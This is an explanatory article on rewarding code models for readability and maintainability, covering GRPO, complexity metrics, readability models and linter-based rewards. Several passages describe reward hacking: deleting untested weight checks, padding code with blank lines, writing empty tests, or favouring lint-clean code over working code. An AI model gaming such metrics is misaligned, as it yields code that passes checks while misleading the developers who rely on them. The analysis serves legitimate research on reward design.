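# Training code models with readability and maintainability rewards

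## How code models are trained and what tests leave out

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. Its developers start with a network that has learned to predict text and source code, then train it further so that its programs do what the instructions ask. They mostly reward it for writing programs that pass tests, which check for the right outputs on a set of inputs. Tests don't measure whether another developer could read the program or change it next year without breaking it. Some researchers have therefore added a reward for readable and maintainable code. To do that, they have to turn a quality that people judge by eye into a number. It is an open question whether a model that learns to raise the number also writes code that developers find clearer.

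### Learning from examples

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts (an instruction, possibly with some existing code) with good answers, then adjust the network to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or part of one) of those answers. Because the model learns by imitation, it picks up the examples' naming, layout and coding habits along with their algorithms.

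People write some of these examples, and stronger "teacher" models write many others. The model can also supply its own through rejection sampling, in which it generates several candidate programs for a prompt and developers run tests on them, then fine-tune the model only on those that pass. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, places this method between imitation and reinforcement learning. The filter removes programs that fail the tests but doesn't select for style among those that pass.

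### Learning from tests

Reinforcement learning requires prompts and a way to score the model's outputs, but no reference answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It can produce many different programs for the same prompt, some more likely than others. In each training step, the policy writes several programs for a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward. An update to the network then makes the high-scoring programs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of prompts.

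The obvious way to score code is to run it. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that execution gives the most faithful reward for code generation wherever compiler or test feedback is available. A reward from running tests is a correctness reward, typically 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Large problem collections exist for this purpose. One of them, TACO, has 25,433 training problems from programming contests, each with example inputs and outputs that serve as tests. The method works even on a small scale. According to the 2025 survey, the Code-R1 project trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,000 problems and raised the share of tasks it solved at the first attempt by 5–6% on HumanEval+, a standard set of short programming tasks.

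Much of this work uses an update rule called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The result of that comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt asks for two functions. `postage(weight)` should return 5 euros for a parcel up to 2 kg, 8 euros up to 10 kg and 14 euros up to 30 kg, and should reject anything heavier. `return_postage(weight)` should return double that price, to cover sending the parcel there and back. The policy samples four programs. Three pass the tests, and the fourth returns the wrong price at exactly 2 kg.

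| Sampled program | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of price bands | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Sum of surcharges | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Chain of if-statements | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Chain with a wrong boundary | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The four squared differences from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433, following the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing each program's difference from the mean (0.25 for a pass, −0.75 for the failure) by 0.433 gives the last column. The update then raises the probability of the three passing programs a little and lowers that of the failing one much more.

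Every token in a program receives that program's advantage, so a well-chosen function name and a clumsy loop in the same passing program get the same upward push. Two rules limit that push. The first is a clipping rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Once a token in a rewarded program has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the sample, making it even more likely doesn't improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 samples rather than four, but the arithmetic is the same.

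The 2017 paper's method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, usually about the same size as the policy, predicts the expected reward, which PPO uses as the baseline for each sample. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

### Two programs with the same reward

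Here is the program with the table of price bands:

```python
PRICE_BANDS = [(2, 5), (10, 8), (30, 14)]  # (up to kg, euros)

def postage(weight):
    for limit, price in PRICE_BANDS:
        if weight <= limit:
            return price
    raise ValueError("parcel too heavy")

def return_postage(weight):
    return 2 * postage(weight)
```

And here is the one with the sum of surcharges:

```python
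def postage(w):
    if w > 30:
        raise ValueError("parcel too heavy")
    return 5 + 3 * (w > 2) + 6 * (w > 10)

def return_postage(w):
    if w > 30:
        raise ValueError("parcel too heavy")
    return 10 + 6 * (w > 2) + 12 * (w > 10)
```

Python counts a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so each surcharge applies only above its threshold weight. The two programs give the same price for every weight, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

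If the carrier raises the middle price from 8 to 9 euros, a developer changes one number in the table version. In the surcharge version, the developer must change the 3 to a 4 and also the 6 next to it to a 5, because otherwise the price of heavy parcels goes up too. The return function requires the same changes doubled, from 6 to 8 and from 12 to 10. Two of these four edits are to numbers that appear to belong to the heavy-parcel price, which isn't meant to change. A developer who changes only the 3 will overcharge everyone with a parcel above 10 kg and leave the return price for the middle band a euro too low in each direction.

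Both programs get a correctness reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.58. If the policy writes surcharge versions more often than tables, nothing in test-only training would correct that.

This limitation of test rewards gets worse as the policy improves. When all four samples pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, describes this as a weakness of GRPO because it leaves little or nothing to learn from easy tasks. That is tolerable for correctness, since the policy has already solved the problem. But when all four programs are correct, one could still compare how well they are written, and the test reward does not use that comparison.

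A quality reward, meaning a reward for any property other than correctness, would restore a difference within such a group. Suppose all four programs pass and the table version gets a bonus of 0.04 for clarity. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the table version's advantage is 1.73, the same as a lone passing program would get among three failures. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus and leaves only the ranking, so even a small and noisy quality score can steer the whole update when every program passes.

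Test-only training can affect the form of a model's responses. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a long failing response receives a smaller penalty. The 2025 survey reports that the standard version of GRPO makes responses longer, particularly incorrect ones. Those responses include the model's reasoning as well as its code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of model-written code, found no direct measurement of whether wordier reasoning leads to wordier programs.

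### Readability, comprehension and maintainability

People use "clean" or "good" code to mean several things. Readability is how easily a reader can follow a piece of code. Comprehension is what the reader can then show they understood, for instance by predicting the program's output or fixing a bug. Maintainability is how easily and safely someone can change the code later. Kadam bases maintainability on two headings in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality: analysability, roughly how well a developer can diagnose the code, and modifiability, roughly how well they can alter it. His review treats readability and maintainability as a single dimension, which makes it easier to sort hundreds of papers but hides some differences between the two.

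For example, a developer asked for the surcharge program's price for a 20 kg parcel will add 5, 3 and 6 and correctly answer 14. An output-prediction task would therefore not reveal the program's problem, which appears only when someone has to change it.

Readers can also misunderstand code that they find easy to read. Most would rate a short function named `get_user` as clear, but would predict its behaviour wrongly if it quietly created a new account whenever it found none. Dense numerical code is unpleasant to read, but a patient reader can trace it to the right answer.

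Code can be easy to read and predict but hard to maintain. If a team pastes the same three-line tax rule into a dozen files, each copy is easy to understand, but someone has to find all twelve when the tax rate changes. A plug-in system has the reverse problem. Adding a feature may take one line, but a newcomer has to follow the program through several files to find out which code runs.

Readability, comprehension and maintainability are different reward targets and need different measurements. Asking developers which of two programs looks clearer measures readability. Comprehension requires a task with a right answer. Maintainability, strictly, requires one person to change the code and another to record how much effort the change took and what it broke. This last measurement takes by far the most work, so it is tempting to substitute one of the easier ones.

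### Why the gap matters more now

At least one person had at some point understood any program written by hand, but that may not be true of a program written by AI. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Engineers at such companies increasingly review code instead of writing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If a model writes a program in minutes and a person needs an hour to check it, most of the time left to save is in the checking.

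There is also evidence that models' code is poor in these neglected qualities. Liu and colleagues, whose count Kadam cites, ran static analysers on 4,066 ChatGPT solutions to short, self-contained tasks and found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of them. SlopCodeBench, a newer benchmark that Kadam also describes, has coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python repositories and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay, and both problems grew worse in most runs. Poor code therefore affects agents as well as human readers, because agents have to build on what they wrote earlier.

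Meanwhile, tests are becoming less informative. By September 2026 the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repair tasks from real software projects. OpenAI had dropped the benchmark in February over contamination, so the figure somewhat overstates the system's ability. Even so, when nearly every program passes, the pass rate is little help in choosing between them.

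### Where a quality reward could come from

Masud and colleagues sort the rewards used for software tasks into three types, based on deterministic tools, comparison with a reference solution, or a learned evaluator. For readability and maintainability, a reference solution is useful only if it is itself well written, and most work has used other sources.

A metric takes the least computation. It is a formula over the program text that measures features such as line length, nesting or the number of separate paths through a function. A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports violations of a list of rules. A linter is a static analyser that checks for style problems and common mistakes. Metrics and analysers give the same program the same score every time. This makes them easy to use in a training loop, but also makes it easy for a policy to meet their exact criteria without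 necessarily improving the code.

The signal can instead come from developers, who compare two programs for the same task and say which is better. Researchers train a reward model on many such comparisons so that it can score programs nobody has reviewed. They can also replace the developers with a judge, a general language model prompted to grade the code, usually against a written list of criteria. Both methods rely on a model's assessment of the code, and Masud and colleagues warn that such scores can drift as the models change. The last option is to give the program to a weaker model and base the reward on whether that model can work out what the code does or use it correctly, rather than on a rating.

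## Readability scores and complexity metrics, and how well they track understanding

Long before code models existed, software engineers devised metrics to help teams find functions that needed attention. Using one of these metrics as a reward would help only if people find code with better scores easier to understand.

### Formulas that count branches and symbols

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. For ordinary code this is one plus the number of places where execution can branch, so each `if` or loop adds 1. The arrangement of the branches doesn't matter, so three `if` statements give 4 whether they are nested or in a row.

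SonarSource, a company that makes code analysers, considered cyclomatic complexity a good measure of how testable code is but a poor measure of how maintainable it is. In 2017 the company introduced Cognitive Complexity to estimate how hard code is to follow. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises the rules. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a condition or a sequence of logical operators, adds 1 to the score. A loop or condition inside another adds 1 more for each level of nesting. Shorthand, such as an operator that supplies a default for a missing value, adds nothing.

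This function adds up what customers owe for orders that have gone out:

```python
def amount_owed(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:           # +1
        if order.shipped:          # +2
            if not order.paid:     # +3
                total += order.price
    return total
```

And this is the same logic with early exits:

```python
def amount_owed(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:           # +1
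        if not order.shipped:      # +2
            continue
        if order.paid:             # +2
            continue
        total += order.price
    return total
```

Both versions have one loop and two conditions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Cognitive Complexity falls from 6 to 5 because the second condition is now nested one level deep instead of two. A plain `continue`, which skips to the next order, adds nothing to the score. Joining the conditions as `if order.shipped and not order.paid` would lower it to 4, with 1 for the loop, 2 for the condition and 1 for the `and`.

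Halstead volume, which dates from 1977, measures how much text there is to take in. An analyser sorts the symbols of a program into operators, such as `+` or `return`, and operands, which are names and values. It then computes

volume = N × log₂(n)

where N is the total number of symbols and n is the number of different ones. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, imagine a reader who pauses at each symbol to look it up in memory. On that picture, a longer text with a larger vocabulary takes more work.

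The Maintainability Index combines these measures with the number of lines. Microsoft's version runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

index = (171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 ln(lines)) × 100 / 171

The weights in the Maintainability Index make it mostly a measure of code length. On the index's 0–100 scale, putting two statements on one line in a 12-line function adds 0.8 points, whereas removing a branch adds only 0.13 if the length and Halstead volume stay the same. Halving both the lines and the volume adds 8.7 points, whatever the code does.

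The two postage programs from the previous section show how the formulas can diverge. To change one price, a developer has to edit one number in the table program and four in the surcharge program.

| Metric | Table of price bands | Sum of surcharges | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Cognitive Complexity | 3 | 2 | Surcharges |
| Halstead volume | 149 | 204 | Table |
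| Maintainability Index | 64.5 | 63.6 | Table, barely |

(The complexity figures add up both functions in each program. The volumes leave out brackets and other punctuation, and the index treats each program as one unit of eight lines.)

The surcharge program scores well on Cognitive Complexity because it makes its decisions by multiplying comparisons, which the metric doesn't count as branches. It scores poorly on volume because it contains the same calculation twice. None of the four formulas measures how many places a developer has to edit when a price changes.

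### Models fitted to readers' ratings

Researchers can fit the weights to people's ratings instead of choosing them by hand. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) had 120 computer science students rate 100 snippets of Java from 1 to 5. Each snippet contained three simple statements plus any neighbouring comments and headers, and the average length was 7.7 lines. They kept the snippets short to separate the look of the code from the difficulty of the problem. They then averaged each snippet's ratings and labelled it "more readable" or "less readable", using a cut-off of 3.14, which separated the averages into two clusters.

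They then described every snippet with 25 features, such as average line length and the largest number of identifiers on any one line, and trained several kinds of classifier to predict the label. The best ones were right about 75–80% of the time on snippets they hadn't trained on. One classifier's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the average rating, compared with 0.55 for a typical student's ratings. That classifier therefore predicts the average opinion better than most individual raters do, but the average doesn't capture disagreement among readers.

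Long lines and many identifiers per line were the best predictors of a low rating. Branches, loops and name length predicted little, and blank lines mattered more than comments. The score correlated at most weakly with cyclomatic complexity. It had some practical value, since developers were more likely to have changed low-scoring functions to fix a bug.

Posnett and colleagues fitted a smaller model to the same ratings. Its three features are Halstead volume, the number of lines, and entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different characters about equally often.

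z = 8.87 − 0.033 × volume + 0.40 × lines − 1.5 × entropy

probability of "more readable" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This model outperformed the one with 25 features. Size alone explained part of the ratings. Classifiers that used only the numbers of lines and characters were right 63% of the time, compared with 75% for those that used the Buse and Weimer features.

The number of lines has a positive coefficient, so the same symbols score better when spread over more lines. Each extra line, even a blank one, multiplies the odds of "more readable" by about 1.5. Ten blank lines would multiply the odds by about 55, apart from a small change in entropy. The Maintainability Index falls as lines of code increase, so a policy could raise it by packing statements together, but raise the readability score by spreading them out.

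The Buse and Weimer model and the three-feature model were both trained on snippets of 4 to 11 lines, and neither transfers well to longer code. Posnett and colleagues ran both on the functions of Lucene, a search library. The Buse and Weimer model rated every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. The three-feature model gave long functions either extremely high or extremely low readability scores, and there were no human ratings to check those scores against.

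Neither model looks at what the words in a program mean. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, added features that do so, at least crudely. One is the share of words in identifiers that appear in an English dictionary, so that `limit` and `price` count in a program's favour but `w` doesn't. Another measures how well a comment matches the code below it:

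consistency = words in both the comment and the identifiers / words in either

One readability model combines textual features with earlier ones and was fitted to three sets of ratings: the Buse and Weimer snippets, a larger collection by Dorn, and 200 new Java methods rated by nine students. The final model has 104 features and classifies about 85% of snippets correctly, according to *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024). A later neural network by Mi and colleagues, which learns its own features, reached 85.3%.

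### Tests of what readers understood

These accuracies measure agreement with readability ratings, not comprehension. Scalabrino also led a study of comprehension. In its first version, *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, 46 participants each tried to understand eight snippets. The researchers recorded how well the participants thought they understood the code, how well they actually did, and how long they took.

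The full study, which Muñoz Barón and colleagues summarise, tested 121 metrics of code, documentation and developer experience on 50 Java methods and 63 professional developers. None captured understandability. One metric correlated weakly with reading time, at 0.11, and eight correlated weakly with developers' ratings, the strongest at −0.13. When Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with several metrics combined, they found a small but statistically significant relationship and suggested that a useful metric might be possible with more data.

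Cognitive Complexity has better evidence. Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets, and computed the metric for each snippet. Most of the experiments asked participants to work out what a program outputs or answer questions about it.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Combined correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range |
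|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness of answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over code with high Cognitive Complexity and rated it as harder, but they got nearly as many answers right as they did on simpler code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers make up for difficult code by spending more time on it. They conclude that Cognitive Complexity is the first metric computed from code alone that reflects at least some aspects of understandability.

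That reading is fair, but the 0.54 is probably too high. The analysis did not adjust for length, and longer snippets tend to have more branches and take longer to read. Nearly all the snippets were also simple, and only two of the ten experiments included any that scored above 15, the level above which SonarSource's analyser reports a function as too complex by default. The researchers therefore could not recommend a threshold, and there is little evidence for using 15 as the cutoff in a reward.

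### The same scores on AI-written code

Sergeyuk and colleagues asked whether existing readability models could guide the training of code models. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo solve programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 working programs of up to 50 lines. They interviewed 15 developers and identified 12 aspects of readability, including structure, naming and nesting. The researchers then asked 390 programmers to rate programs on these aspects and say whether each program was readable.

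The programmers agreed with one another only slightly. Their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, even though the list of aspects was meant to give them a common standard. After dropping 11 programs with no clear majority, the researchers had 93 that most raters called readable and 16 that most called unreadable. They compared these verdicts with four models, using a correlation for yes-or-no labels on which 0 again means chance:

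| Model | Programs it classed as readable, out of 120 | Correlation with developers' majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi and colleagues | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett and colleagues | 118 | −0.036 |
| Dorn | 77 | −0.038 |

Three models that had classified more than 80% of older snippets correctly did no better than chance here, and Sergeyuk and colleagues concluded that they were poorly suited as a training objective. The Scalabrino model did modestly better. Kadam reports a similar correlation for it, 0.31, with human ratings of Java on a second benchmark, CoReEval. The comparison of all four models used only 16 unreadable programs and one old code model. Raters also disagreed so much that even a perfect model of the average reader would often contradict an individual reader.

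Kadam also cites two results that concern code structure more than appearance. MaintainCoder tested whether programs still worked after their requirements changed, and found that cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index moved in opposite directions. Multi-agent systems produced code with a high index, but that code became less correct after a change. This is close to a direct test of maintainability, and the index failed to predict the result. In a study of C# tasks, structural quality had almost no correlation with correctness (0.075). Structural scores would therefore add information that tests don't provide, but this doesn't show that the information is useful.

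*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the largest comparison, suggests that much of what these metrics measure is code length. Three AI models each used descriptions of 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects to write new versions. The AI versions were about half as long, averaging 6.6 lines in Python compared with 12.8 for the human originals.

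On the Maintainability Index, the AI versions scored 7 to 10 points higher in every language, about the gain the formula gives for halving a function's length. Improta and colleagues suggest that the higher scores may reflect shorter functions rather than better code. They think the AI functions are shorter largely because they leave out things such as error handling, edge cases and input checks.

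They also tested whether the metrics could predict how many defects a static analyser would find. At first the metrics seemed to work. In human-written Java, for example, cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of defects. But a long function has more lines in which an analyser can find something, and when Improta and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the relationship disappeared:

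| Metric (human-written Java) | Correlation with defects | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The relationship reversed for Python functions written by DeepSeek-Coder, one of the three AI models, where those with a lower Halstead volume had more defects in function and class design (adjusted correlation −0.45). The model tended to write simple scaffolding that it never used, which scores well on a complexity metric.

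An analyser identified these defects, and no developer read the functions for the study, so it can't show that complexity metrics fail to predict human understanding. It does show how easily length can be mistaken for quality, and most of the studies with human readers don't rule out this mistake.

### What a policy would learn from these scores

A policy trained on the Maintainability Index would first learn to write less code. Sometimes that would improve the program, for instance by removing duplicated logic, but the policy could also delete code that the tests don't cover. Suppose no test of the postage program includes a parcel above 30 kg. Deleting the weight check from both surcharge functions raises the program's index from 63.6 to 71.8, above the table program's 64.5, and cuts its Cognitive Complexity to 0. The program still passes its tests, but it now quotes 14 euros for a 40 kg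 parcel.

The other scores are easy to game too. A policy could add blank lines to satisfy the Posnett model, or write comments that repeat the names in the code to raise the consistency feature in the Scalabrino model. It could lower Cognitive Complexity by turning conditions into arithmetic, as the surcharge program does. The correlations with human judgement come from code whose authors mostly weren't trying to raise these scores, so they are weak evidence about code from a policy trained to do so.

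Researchers also validated the metrics on different comparisons from those training would use. Most of the evidence comes from comparing snippets that do different things, so some of the correlation between Cognitive Complexity and reading time may reflect that harder problems need more branches. GRPO compares programs written for the same prompt, which holds the difficulty of the problem constant. A metric could separate hard tasks from easy ones quite well and still be poor at identifying the clearer of two solutions.

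GRPO would make such mistakes more harmful, because its scaling can make a small difference count as much as a large one, as with the clarity bonus in the previous section. In a group of only the two original postage programs, the table program's lead of 0.9 points on the index would have the same effect as a lead of 30.

Of the scores covered here, Cognitive Complexity has the best evidence on reading time and the Scalabrino model has the best evidence on AI-written code. Neither is accurate enough to be worth maximising. A more cautious design would penalise only extreme values, such as very deep nesting, and give no further reward once a program is within the normal range. The policy would then gain less from small changes in the score, although setting the normal range would still require judgement. A second policy could be trained with a reward for short code alone, as a comparison.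 If developers found the second policy's programs just as clear, the metric would have contributed nothing beyond length.

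## Rewards computed from linters and static analysers

A static analyser lists particular faults, such as an unused import, and gives the line where each one occurs. These findings are easier to act on than a complexity metric's single score for a whole function, because a developer can check each one and a policy can often remove it with a single edit. To turn findings into a reward, researchers have to decide how much to penalise each one. The analyser reports only faults that someone has written a rule for.

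### From findings to a score

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a reward of this kind for Python. They started from a list of code weaknesses published by the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry body, and looked for tools that could detect them. Radon and Xenon measure complexity, Vulture finds unused code, and Pylint checks structure, naming and documentation. Bandit looks for security risks, and Mypy checks that values have the right types. Robeyns and Aitchison wrote their own checks for weaknesses these tools miss, such as loops with no exit condition. Running all the checks takes well under a second per program.

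Suppose the policy adds this function to the postage program with the table of price bands:

```python
import math

def price_list(weights):
    text = ""
    for weight in weights:
        try:
            text += f"{weight} kg: {postage(weight)} euros\n"
        except:
            pass
    return text
```

With the documentation and type annotation rules switched off, the analysers might report three findings. The program never uses `math`. The loop builds a string piece by piece, which can be slow for long lists. The bare `except` hides every error, including mistakes in the function itself.

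Each finding has one of five severities, and each severity has a weight: 0.5 for info, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. Robeyns and Aitchison add up the weights of all the findings to get W, then compute

quality score = 1 / (1 + W)

If the bare `except` counts as medium and the other two findings as low, W is 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 and the score is 1/5.5, or 0.18. Fixing the faults one at a time raises it as follows:

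| Fix | W afterwards | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.5 | 0.18 | |
| Catch only the error for heavy parcels | 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Build the string in one step | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Delete the unused import | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last fix is the most trivial, but it gains more than the first two combined. Deleting the import first would have gained only 0.04. For the same reason, severity matters less than one might expect. Removing a critical finding from a program with W = 20 raises the score by 0.04, whereas removing an info finding from an otherwise clean program raises it by 0.33.

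GRPO reduces this effect when the samples for a prompt are about equally messy, because it rescales reward differences within each group. The shape of the curve matters more in mixed groups, where a program with no findings scores far above the rest.

W is a total that is not adjusted for length, so the score favours short code, and an empty program would get a perfect 1.

The quality score makes up 50% of the full reward, the share of tests passed makes up 30%, and the remaining 20% depends on whether the answer contains one properly formatted block of code. The policy earns the quality part whether or not the program works, so a program that fails every test but has no findings receives 0.70, while one that passes every test but has the three findings above receives 0.59.

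### Results for three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison found that standard benchmarks were too simple to show differences in code quality, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems, each with flawed starter code to improve, a good solution and a set of tests. They then used GRPO to train three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, once with the quality score in the reward and once without. The table gives the results on held-out problems.

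| Model | Quality without → with | Share of tests passed without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

Quality rose for all three, but the same analysers computed both the reward and this measure, so the rise mainly shows that the policies learned to produce what was rewarded. There was also limited room to improve. A single low-severity finding halves a program's score, so averages of 0.77 to 0.86 without the quality reward mean that many solutions already had few or no findings.

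Quality improved without any loss of correctness only for Qwen and Llama, although the paper draws that conclusion without excepting OLMo. OLMo's pass rate fell by 8.8 percentage points, a loss of more than a quarter of the tests it had been passing. It was the smallest model and the weakest at solving the problems, so writing clean code may have been an easier way for it to earn reward than writing working code. Robeyns and Aitchison didn't test this explanation.

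### What the human comparison tested

To check whether the policy had merely learned to exploit the analysers, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions to held-out problems, one from Qwen trained with the quality reward and one from Qwen trained without it. The annotators, whom the paper describes as experts, saw each pair in random order without knowing which model had written which solution, and were told only to choose the snippet they thought was of higher quality. They chose the one from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

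That clear preference makes it unlikely that the policy had mostly learned tricks that make code look worse. Some solutions printed in the paper are plainly better. In one, the program that adds up a shopping bill no longer has an unused import or a variable it sets but never reads.

However, the comparison didn't separate quality from correctness. Qwen's solutions also passed more tests after training with the quality reward, and the paper warns that paired solutions may behave differently or contain bugs. In one printed pair, both programs should count the out-of-order items in a list, but the one from the model trained without the quality reward sorts the list first, so its count is always zero. An annotator who noticed this would choose the other program regardless of readability.

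Annotators could also have responded to the features that the reward counts, such as type annotations, which specify what kind of value a function takes or returns. In another printed solution, the model trained for quality added an annotation specifying that the function returns a whole number, but the function sometimes returns the word "Overflow". A careful reader would find this misleading, but someone choosing quickly between two snippets might just notice that only one has annotations. The model trained for quality also wrote shorter code on average, which may have helped it.

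The annotators gave an overall preference but didn't predict what the code would do or change it, so the result is weak evidence about comprehension or maintainability. It also covers only Qwen, which had the largest gains in both quality and correctness. A stricter comparison would use pairs of programs that both pass the tests and have similar lengths.

### Other ways to build the reward

Pylint can also supply the whole quality score by itself. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, used it to train diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Their reward was Pylint's overall score out of 10, divided by 10, and they paid it only to code that parsed. By default, Pylint computes that score as

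score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other findings) / statements

Dividing by the number of statements reverses the incentive on length. A program with two minor findings in 10 statements scores 8. If the policy adds 10 pointless but clean statements, the score rises to 9.

Ouyang and colleagues used Pylint scores as the reward in place of tests, to help models that rarely solved a problem. GRPO learns from differences in reward between samples. When every sample fails the tests, the test rewards are all the same, but the Pylint scores still differ. The scores also reflect some real bugs, such as undefined names. The model DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of the HumanEval tasks after training on Pylint scores, compared with 53.9% after training on tests. On two other benchmarks, the gain was less than one percentage point.

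Most of the HumanEval gain probably didn't come from linting, because a model trained with a reward that only checked whether the answer contained code reached 65.2%. Ouyang and colleagues measured correctness, not readability, so their results don't show whether the Pylint reward made the code clearer.

Both designs give the whole program a single score, so GRPO applies the penalty for one unused import to every token in the program.

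In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) run Ruff, a fast Python linter, and penalise the specific tokens responsible for each finding. The penalty for an unused import, for example, falls on the import line. They train with PPO and combine this penalty with other rewards, including those for valid syntax and passing tests.

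A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. But Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues didn't report how many findings remained or train a version without the Ruff term, so the linter's contribution is unknown. Tracing blame to tokens also works best for faults with a clear location. In the surcharge version of the postage program, the fault is in how several numbers relate, so no single token is to blame.

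Rewarding static properties of code goes back at least to *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, by Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023). They trained Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to write unit tests in C#. Their analyser checked each test for good features, such as an assertion (a statement of what the result should be), and bad ones, such as an `if` statement. A test scored −1 if its syntax was invalid, 0 if it was valid but lacked the desired property, and 1 if it was valid and had the property. They trained a second model to predict these scores, and PPO used its predictions as the reward.

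The best version rewarded tests both for calling the method under test and for avoiding conditions and exception handling. The share of tests with an assertion rose by 23 percentage points to 96.5%, although assertions weren't part of the reward. One likely reason is that about a third of the calls to the method under test are inside an assertion. Rewarding four properties together worked less well than rewarding some pairs.

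Steenhoek and colleagues also found that the model wrote repeated assertions, repeated comments or empty tests when they skipped an initial round of fine-tuning on good examples. An empty test gets a full score on one part of the reward because it has valid syntax and contains no `if` statement. The researchers avoided the problem by checking several properties on held-out code and keeping the version of the model that did best overall. They didn't run the generated tests, so they couldn't tell whether the assertions checked anything useful. Kadam's review found that in later work, policies trained on a single automated quality signal also sometimes wrote trivial code.

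### What analysers can and can't detect

An analyser is good at finding things that are missing, unused or over a fixed limit, but it can't determine whether the code suits its purpose.

| What an analyser can report | What it can't judge |
|---|---|
| An import, variable or function that nothing uses | Whether code that does run is needed |
| A missing docstring (a description of what a function does) | Whether the description is true or useful |
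| A missing or inconsistent type annotation | Whether the data has a sensible structure |
| Too many arguments, branches or lines | Whether the functions divide the problem in a natural way |
| A name in the wrong letter case | Whether the name describes what the code does |
| Identical blocks of code | The same decision repeated in different forms |

Rewards based on static analysis often target missing annotations. REAL, the training framework in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, treats them as a maintainability fault.

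One of the training problems from Robeyns and Aitchison shows a limit of rule-based rewards. The starter code adds up the priorities of some tasks, and it converts category names into codes with MD5, an outdated hash function, before comparing them. Bandit can report MD5 as insecure, and a policy can clear the warning by switching to a newer hash function. But the hashing is unnecessary, since the program could compare the names directly. No rule covers unnecessary hashing, because whether it is needed depends on what the program is for.

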